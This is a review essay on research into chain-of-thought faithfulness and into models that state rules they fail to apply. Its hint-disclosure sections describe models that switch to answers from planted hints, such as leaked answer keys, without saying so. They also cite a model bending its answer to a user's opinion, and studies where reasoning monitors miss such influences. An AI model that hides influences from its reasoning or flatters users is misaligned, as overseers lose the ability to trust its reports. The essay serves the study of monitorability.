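Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered its reasoning to see whether the answer changed. In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model reasoned that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option.

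One test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first of four sentences, the other three did not change it. In another test, a second model puts a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continues from there. In the television example, the second model changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the corrupted step affected its answer.

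Two further tests checked whether the written reasoning improved accuracy for reasons other than its content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so the benefit did not come merely from extra computation. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, so the model was probably not storing information in its choice of words.

The effect of the reasoning steps depended heavily on the task. They changed the model's answer on more than 60% of algebra problems, but on less than 10% of questions in three school science question sets.

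Lanham and colleagues did not repeat all these tests on models of other sizes because of the cost. They compared models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters using a simpler measure:

*match rate = questions answered the same way with and without reasoning ÷ all questions*

A high match rate suggests that the model doesn't need the steps. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the 175-billion-parameter model had a higher match rate than the 13-billion-parameter model. The 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest match rate of any size on six sets, and the researchers suspect that smaller models were too weak to benefit from reasoning at all. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, the match rate rose with model size and was higher for easier sums.

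Their explanation is that a model able to answer without the steps need not use them, so they suggest choosing a less capable model when faithful reasoning is important. However, they acknowledge that a model may describe its method correctly even when it doesn't need the written reasoning. For instance, it might write out the same calculation it can do internally.

### Correcting for a favourite letter

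*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) measured the match rate in three families of open models. Among the Llama 2 models, the rate generally rose with size, as in the earlier study. Among the much smaller Pythia models, the smallest had the highest match rates, although they did no better than guessing. They mostly chose the same letter whatever the question, so their answers matched with or without reasoning.

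To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options, asked the model again without reasoning, and counted how often it chose the same letter as before:

*corrected score = match rate ÷ share of questions with the same letter after shuffling*

In an invented example, a small model always answers "A". A large model usually picks the same answer wherever it appears in the list, so the letter it gives usually changes when the order of the options changes.

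| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 100% | 90% |
| Same letter after shuffling | 100% | 30% |
| Corrected score | 1.0 | 3.0 |

A higher score means the model depends less on its reasoning. Before the correction, the small model seems to depend on its reasoning slightly less than the large one does, but after the correction, the large model seems to depend on its reasoning far less than the small one does.

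The researchers also put the options in a different order when the model answered with reasoning than when it answered without. On a set of easy science questions, this reduced the smallest Pythia model's match rate from 100% to 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. The largest Llama 2 model's rate fell only from 92% to 89%.

The corrected score followed accuracy closely. A straight line based on accuracy accounts for 74% of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74), but only 2.5% of the variation in the uncorrected match rate. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure shows how faithful the reasoning is, and reject the conclusion that a more accurate model must be less faithful.

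Much of this link follows from arithmetic. If a model is right on 92% of questions with reasoning and 92% without, it must give the same answer both times on at least 84% of them, however it uses its reasoning. The correction strengthens the link because an accurate model's answer letter changes more often when the options are shuffled, which makes the divisor smaller.

The original trend therefore partly holds despite the reply. Larger models often reach the same answer without writing out their reasoning, but the match rate can't show whether the reasoning they do write is false.

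*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, January 2026) used a similar measure. Mehta had four models write 1, 5 or 20 solutions to each of 100 grade-school mathematics problems and took the most common answer. He then calculated the share of solutions whose answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.5, this share rose from 27% with one solution to 89% with five, then fell to 66% with 20. For the other models, it changed by about 10 percentage points or less.

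The jump is hard to believe. The model wrote each solution separately, so sampling more of them should make the average more precise without moving it much. The reported accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible with 100 problems, which suggests missing data or a processing error. The study is therefore poor evidence that sampling more answers makes reasoning more or less faithful.

### When the answer is settled early

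Evidence from inside the models better supports the explanation proposed in 2023. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. It also used another language model to check whether the reasoning written so far had reached an answer.

On questions that mostly required recalling facts, the probes could often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start of its reasoning, long before it was clear from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the reader improved at about the same rate over the course of the reasoning, so the model seemed to be using the written steps to reach its answer. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar but weaker contrast.

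Boppana and colleagues then used only the easier questions to compare R1 with four smaller models trained on its solutions. The final answer was generally detectable earlier in larger models, although models with 7 to 32 billion parameters hardly differed. A larger model has probably learned more facts, so it needs the written steps for fewer of these questions.

Another study found that models differed widely in ways their size did not explain. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 leading models and checked whether the answer changed. On grade-school mathematics, a deletion changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, but only 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A group of small models, with up to 8 billion parameters each, averaged 55%.

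Basu and Chakraborty attribute the differences to whether developers used reinforcement learning to train the models to reason. Their evidence is weak. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok 4's reasoning mode, so Basu and Chakraborty classified that model by its behaviour, which is what they were trying to explain. They also count two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, as trained to reason with reinforcement learning, but these appear to be the distilled models described earlier, which learned by imitating R1's solutions.

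Deleting one sentence at a time can also make reasoning look less important than it is. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one can leave the model's answer unchanged, even if the model would fail with both deleted.

### A task that models could not do without the steps

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, October 2026) reported that larger models followed their written steps more often, the opposite of the trend in the 2023 study. The models had to track four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement in a model's reasoning with a wrong one and let the model continue.

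A shortened example shows how this works. In the right-hand column, Xin's edit changes the arrangement after the second swap.

| Instruction | Correct arrangement | Arrangement with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | **A C B D** |
| Swap boxes 1 and 4 | D C A B | D C B A |

A model that relies on its written steps should answer D C B A, while one that has tracked the letters internally could ignore the edit and answer D C A B. Each arrangement follows from the previous one, so both expected answers are unambiguous.

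Xin tested 25 versions of open models, including three families with a range of sizes:

| Family | Share of edits the model followed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B 18%, 1.7B 85%, 4B 91%, 8B 94%, 14B 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B 27%, 4B 85%, 12B 98% |
| Llama 3 | 1B 7%, 3B 29%, 8B 73% |

These results differ from the 2023 ones mainly because the task is different. Without written steps, the models that could do the task were right only about 4% of the time on problems with four or more swaps, no better than guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. But with only two swaps, the Qwen3 models' accuracy without written steps rose from 9% for the smallest to 58% for the largest. Xin expects larger models to eventually rely less on written steps for such short problems, which would match the 2023 results.

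Whether a model needs to write out its steps depends on how hard the task is for that model. On a fixed task, written reasoning may matter less as models improve, but on the hardest tasks a model can do, it is more likely to be part of how the model gets the answer. This is more hopeful for frontier comparisons than the result from mathematics, where the most impressive proofs were among the hardest to understand.

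The claim that larger models rely more on their steps needs some caution, because a model that makes mistakes with swaps will fail to carry an edit through correctly even if it relies on the text completely. Across all 25 models, the share of edits followed correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of the steps they wrote. Xin therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where the model's steps were correct up to the edit, and the share still rose with size.

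This control doesn't rule out mistakes made after the edit, which seem to explain most of the small models' failures. Models rarely ignored the edit and returned to the correct sequence. The smallest Qwen3 model did so 3% of the time, while 55% of its responses followed a third sequence and 24% had no readable answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models rarely ignore their written steps on this task than it is that larger models depend on those steps more.

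Whether a model recovers from an inserted mistake also depends on the type of mistake. Xin cites work by Ashwath Vaithinathan Aravindan and Mayank Kejriwal in which larger models recovered better from mistakes inserted into mathematical solutions. In a word problem, the model can recalculate from the numbers in the question, but to recover from a wrong arrangement of boxes, it would have to redo every earlier swap internally. A model that corrects an inserted mistake is more useful, but it looks less dependent on its written reasoning.

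Xin's study tested only one kind of task, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, with Qwen3's long reasoning mode switched off. Much larger models may be able to do longer sequences of swaps internally.

### Whether models mention a planted hint

A model can follow its written steps closely and still omit something that influenced them. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

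In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the answer the hint suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

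The models disclosed the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate had almost no relation to model size, measured as the number of parameters a model uses for each token (R² = 0.07). QwQ and OLMo 3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ disclosed the hint in 56% of cases and OLMo 3.1 in 81%. ByteDance has not published the size of Seed-1.6-Flash by this measure.

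The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint offered as the answer | Share of influenced answers with the hint disclosed |
|---|---|
| An answer the model had supposedly given before | 35.5% |
| The opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expected | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

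The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to the first position and added no text for the model to mention. Models disclosed hints about cheating much more often than hints that appealed to authority or consistency. Young suggests that safety training may make models more likely to comment on rule-breaking.

Young also concludes that model family and training predict disclosure better than size does. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same developer in two cases, with DeepSeek rising from 75% to 90% and Qwen from 56% to 68%. But the study did not vary training alone, and models trained with reinforcement learning were at both ends of the ranking.

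A model's accuracy seems to predict its rate of disclosure better than its size does. The correlation between accuracy without hints and rate of disclosure, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.69. This is uncertain with only 12 models, but we would expect a negative correlation if disclosure got worse as performance improved.

The rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. A second method, which combined keyword searches with three other language models, gave an overall rate of 83%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under that method but seventh when Claude was the judge. The wording of the hints may matter too. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 75% of influential hints in this study but 39% in an earlier one by Yanda Chen and others, which used less explicit hints.

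Users who see only the final answer would learn much less. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87% of the models' reasoning traces but only 29% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Training models to disclose an influence

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also found no clear benefit from size until they trained models to disclose hints. They ran each model with and without a hint. A second model read the reasoning written with the hint and predicted the answer the first model would give without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to say whether the hint had affected it. Hase and Potts then trained the first model on the versions that led to correct predictions.

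In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat their husband's doughnut, and added that they thought the answer was no. GPT-OSS-120B answered no. Its reasoning mentioned their opinion but not its effect on the answer. After training, the model still went along with the user, but its reasoning now showed why. It wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's view.

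The researchers scored how well the monitor could detect an influence:

*score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared)*

A monitor that never flags anything scores zero, and one that detects half of the influenced answers and wrongly flags a fifth of the others scores √(0.5 × 0.8), or 63%.

Before training, the Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35% for disclosure on hints not used in training. Afterwards, the smaller scored 61% and the larger 70%. Greater size may therefore have helped the model learn to disclose hints, though it made no difference beforehand. This advantage is uncertain because the 235-billion-parameter model did not clearly outperform one with 30 billion.

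This fits the idea that explanations lag because developers have not rewarded them. Asking for faithful reasoning worked less well than training for it. Even with the best instructions, the largest Qwen model scored 25 points lower than it did after training. But the training carried over poorly to hints against a particular answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, where the score rose only from 53% to 57%. In a separate version of the training, which used related questions instead of hints, the monitor's accuracy improved by about two points at most.

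### Needing, following and disclosing

These studies appear to conflict partly because they use "faithfulness" for three different properties:

| Property | How researchers test it | How it changed with size |
|---|---|---|
| Needing the steps | Remove them and see whether the model can still answer | Larger models needed them less on easier tasks, but no model with up to 14 billion parameters could track four or more swaps without them |
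| Following the steps | Cut them short or change them and see whether the answer changes | Larger models followed edits more often in the box task, largely because they made fewer mistakes |
| Disclosing an influence | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it | Almost no relation across 12 open models |

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a prompt includes a professor's suggested answer to a long calculation, and the model chooses a method that leads to that answer. The model may need every written step and follow each one exactly, yet never mention the professor. Another model that could answer without written reasoning may truthfully write that it is accepting the professor's answer.

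*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that a model's written reasoning can leave out important influences even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. The study tested only harmless behaviour in models with up to 31 billion parameters. Xin also cites research finding that more capable models tend to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, but that monitoring works better when these influences shape the intermediate steps and not just the final answer.

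## Stating a rule and applying it

A chain of thought describes how a model reached one answer. People also ask models for general rules, such as what makes a poem a sonnet, and a model may be better or worse at stating a rule than at following it. The same is true of people. Most native English speakers notice at once that "the dogs sleeps" is wrong, though some couldn't say why. A student can also memorise a definition for an exam and then fail to recognise an example.

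### Knowing which sentence is right

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compares two ways of testing what a model knows about grammar. It uses 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ only in the form of one word, which makes one of them ungrammatical. All the pairs concern agreement, such as whether a plural subject has a plural verb.

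To measure implicit knowledge, the researchers don't ask the model anything. They calculate the probability that it gives to each sentence, and count the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher one. To measure explicit knowledge, they show the model both sentences, ask which is grammatically correct, and tell it to reply only "1" or "2". They call the difference between the two scores the inarticulate gap:

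*gap = accuracy from probabilities − accuracy from questions*

Suppose a model gives "The dogs sleep" a probability of one in a million and "The dogs sleeps" one in fifty million. The correct sentence has the higher probability, so the model's probability score is 1. If it then replies "2" to the question, its question score is 0, and the gap for this pair is 1 − 0 = 1. A model that got 95 pairs in 100 right by probability and 70 by question would have a gap of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

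The table gives the gap for Google's Gemma 3 models in the seven languages with the most text on the web, which include English, Russian and Spanish. A base model has learned only to predict text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

| Gemma 3 model | Gap, base model | Gap after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.473 | 0.228 |
| 4B | 0.274 | 0.079 |
| 12B | 0.118 | 0.062 |
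| 27B | 0.070 | 0.038 |

Much of the gap in the small base models probably comes from the format of the question. A base model continues text and hasn't been trained to follow a request to reply "1" or "2". Across all 101 languages, the smallest one answered 49.6% of the questions correctly, no better than guessing, although it gave the right sentence a higher probability 77.3% of the time. Because a model that can't answer in the required format will fail however much grammar it knows, Chen and Jumelet use the base models' gap as a baseline for judging the models with further training.

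The narrowing still shows that answers can improve faster than the knowledge behind them. Between the smallest and largest base models, the question score across all languages rose by about 24 percentage points, to 73.2%, while the probability score rose by only 7, to 84.2%. The lag therefore shrank, though the question score had far more room to rise.

### What further training changed

The scores behind the remaining gap in the largest Gemma 3 model cast doubt on its apparent near-halving after further training. The next table gives each score before and after further training for the same seven languages. The question scores are calculated from the published probability scores and gaps.

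| Model | Accuracy from probabilities | Accuracy from questions | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 97.1% → 95.3% | 61.9% → 72.0% | 35.2 → 23.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 98.6% → 95.2% | 91.6% → 91.3% | 7.0 → 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, 35B | 97.9% → 97.0% | 96.8% → 96.7% | 1.1 → 0.3 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 98.9% → 91.8% | 98.5% → 98.4% | 0.3 → −6.6 |

Only Llama 3 got better at answering the questions. Gemma 3's gap narrowed because its probability score fell. A similar fall made Gemma 4's gap negative, which makes the model look better at stating rules than at applying them. For example, its base version gave a higher probability to "Many details remain to be worked out", while the version with further training gave a higher probability to the sentence with "remains". Some of this decline may come from the test itself, because the researchers put the sentences inside a chat format for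 the models with further training, where a bare sentence is unusual.

The gap doesn't shrink smoothly with size in every family either. After further training, the Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters had a gap of 0.433, while the next larger one had a gap of 0.049. The 8-billion-parameter model scored close to chance across all languages. Its base version got 70% right, so it had probably lost the ability to answer in this format. Chen and Jumelet switched off the models' option to reason before answering, and reasoning might have helped.

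A small gap can also mean that a model knows very little. In the 36 languages with the least text on the web, Gemma 3's gap after further training was between 0.035 and 0.062 at every model size. But even the largest model gave the right sentence a higher probability only 62% of the time, so it had little knowledge that it could fail to express. Probability scores can also understate what a model knows. When the researchers introduced each sentence with a phrase in the same language, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" for German, the scores in these 36 languages rose by about two points on average.

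The study covers only agreement, and choosing "1" or "2" is much easier than stating a rule. A model could pick the right sentence every time and still be unable to explain that a plural subject needs a plural verb. The gap therefore measures only whether a model can answer a direct question about something it already does.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the model consulted its own knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025), the English study that Chen and Jumelet extended, tested whether a model's answers about grammar matched its own probabilities better than they matched a nearly identical model's. It concluded that the 21 open models tested could not introspect in this sense. This agrees with the later finding that models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than another model trained on the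 same examples.

Models' answers can also fail to reflect information in their internal activity on subjects other than grammar. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes a test of social bias in which the right answer to about half the questions is "undetermined". An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model chose that option only 13–27% of the time and answered 60–68% of the questions correctly. Probes that read the model's internal activity reached 78–89%. The researchers suspect that a tendency to give definite answers overrides what the model has computed internally. However, probes learn from labelled examples, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. The difference was also comparatively small on tests of factual knowledge.

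### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for the opposite problem. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to decide whether examples fit a concept, generate new examples under set conditions, and edit examples to make them fit or stop fitting.

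In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. The model could state the rule and recognise a violation, but broke the rule in its own writing. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

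They report failure rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly. The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, but the researchers doubled that error rate because guessing gets half of these questions wrong and they wanted 1 to mean no better than chance.

The next table removes the doubling and averages the seven models' results in each field.

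| Field | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising examples from game theory and by far the worst at producing them. If these failures came simply from not understanding the concepts, we might expect the same field to be hardest in both tasks. The conditions the examples had to meet probably explain part of the difference. A model might have to write a payoff table for a game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing) and no number used twice. A person who understood the concept perfectly could easily make a mistake doing that without paper. Each model also produced only about ten examples per field, so the figures for generation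 are rough.

### Objections to the measure

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can define a concept clearly can also use it. They argue that people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can show whether a person understands. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, their correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that they understand.

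In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong rejects that assumption because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The critic still expects people to make fewer mistakes than the models did, but wishes the study had measured this. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, and only selected mistakes they thought a person who understood the concept would not make. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim that no human who could give the definition would fail in these ways. That is plausible for "out" and "soft", but much less so for a table of payoffs.

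Some of the answer keys are also open to dispute. To test how well models classify psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority verdict of three psychologists as the right answer. Whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so a model that disagrees with the majority may still understand the term. Classification errors were most common in this field.

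Another of their tests needs no outside answer key. A model writes an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate conversation whether the text is an example. With the doubling removed, the two steps were inconsistent in about 11% of cases. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only 1.5% for o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. This inconsistency therefore seems to be a fault of particular models rather than of language models in general.

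A model can be consistent and still use a concept incorrectly, though. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 (2% against 6.5%). It misclassified somewhat fewer examples, but got 52% of its edits wrong, compared with 36% for V3. The seven models in the main test all date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of the best models in late 2026.

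### Missing skill or unused skill

When a model states a rule correctly and then breaks it, it may lack the skill or have it and fail to use it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle which. They object to the image of a facade, because GPT-4o really could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the error. They think different parts of a model may handle explaining, doing and checking, with much less coordination than in a person. The part that could find a rhyme might be missing, inactive, wrongly applied or outweighed by others.

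In an experiment on matching parentheses, researchers looked inside the models and found that reliable mechanisms were already active, but unreliable ones outweighed them. When the researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. A test of behaviour alone would have suggested that the models lacked this skill.

A related test from October 2026 also found skill that models had but did not use. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave three models short stories and asked what a character knew, then what the character would do. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, a model might correctly answer that the shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, but then predict that the shopper will put the carton back.

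An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, while guessing between the two options would have scored 50%. The model must have been making a systematic mistake, perhaps by predicting what someone who knew all the facts would do. Reminding it of the character's state of mind raised the score to 63.2%, so much of the failure came from not using what it could already identify. But that score is not far above guessing, and it's unclear whether the remaining errors came from a missing skill.

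The difference also depended on the model and the test. On the same stories, the three models were between 21 and 72 percentage points more accurate at identifying states of mind than at applying them, including when judging whether an action was reasonable. On another set of stories, the difference ranged from about 8 points to slightly below zero. On a third set, which followed characters through several scenes, a Qwen model was 7 points better at working out how the characters' states of mind changed than at identifying them. All three models were fairly small, with at most 20 billion parameters.

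These experiments show that models can be better or worse at explaining than at doing. They can't show which is more common, because each used different tasks and defined explaining differently. Only the grammar study compared models of different sizes within the same families, so the others don't show whether the advantage of explaining over doing grows or shrinks as models improve.

In the study by Mancoridis and colleagues, models correctly defined almost every concept, including many that they then misused, so a correct definition was weak evidence that they could apply the concept. To measure how strong that evidence is, researchers would have to compare how often models fail after correct definitions and after incorrect ones. The study reports only failures after correct definitions, and only 13 of the 224 definitions were incorrect, which left few for comparison.
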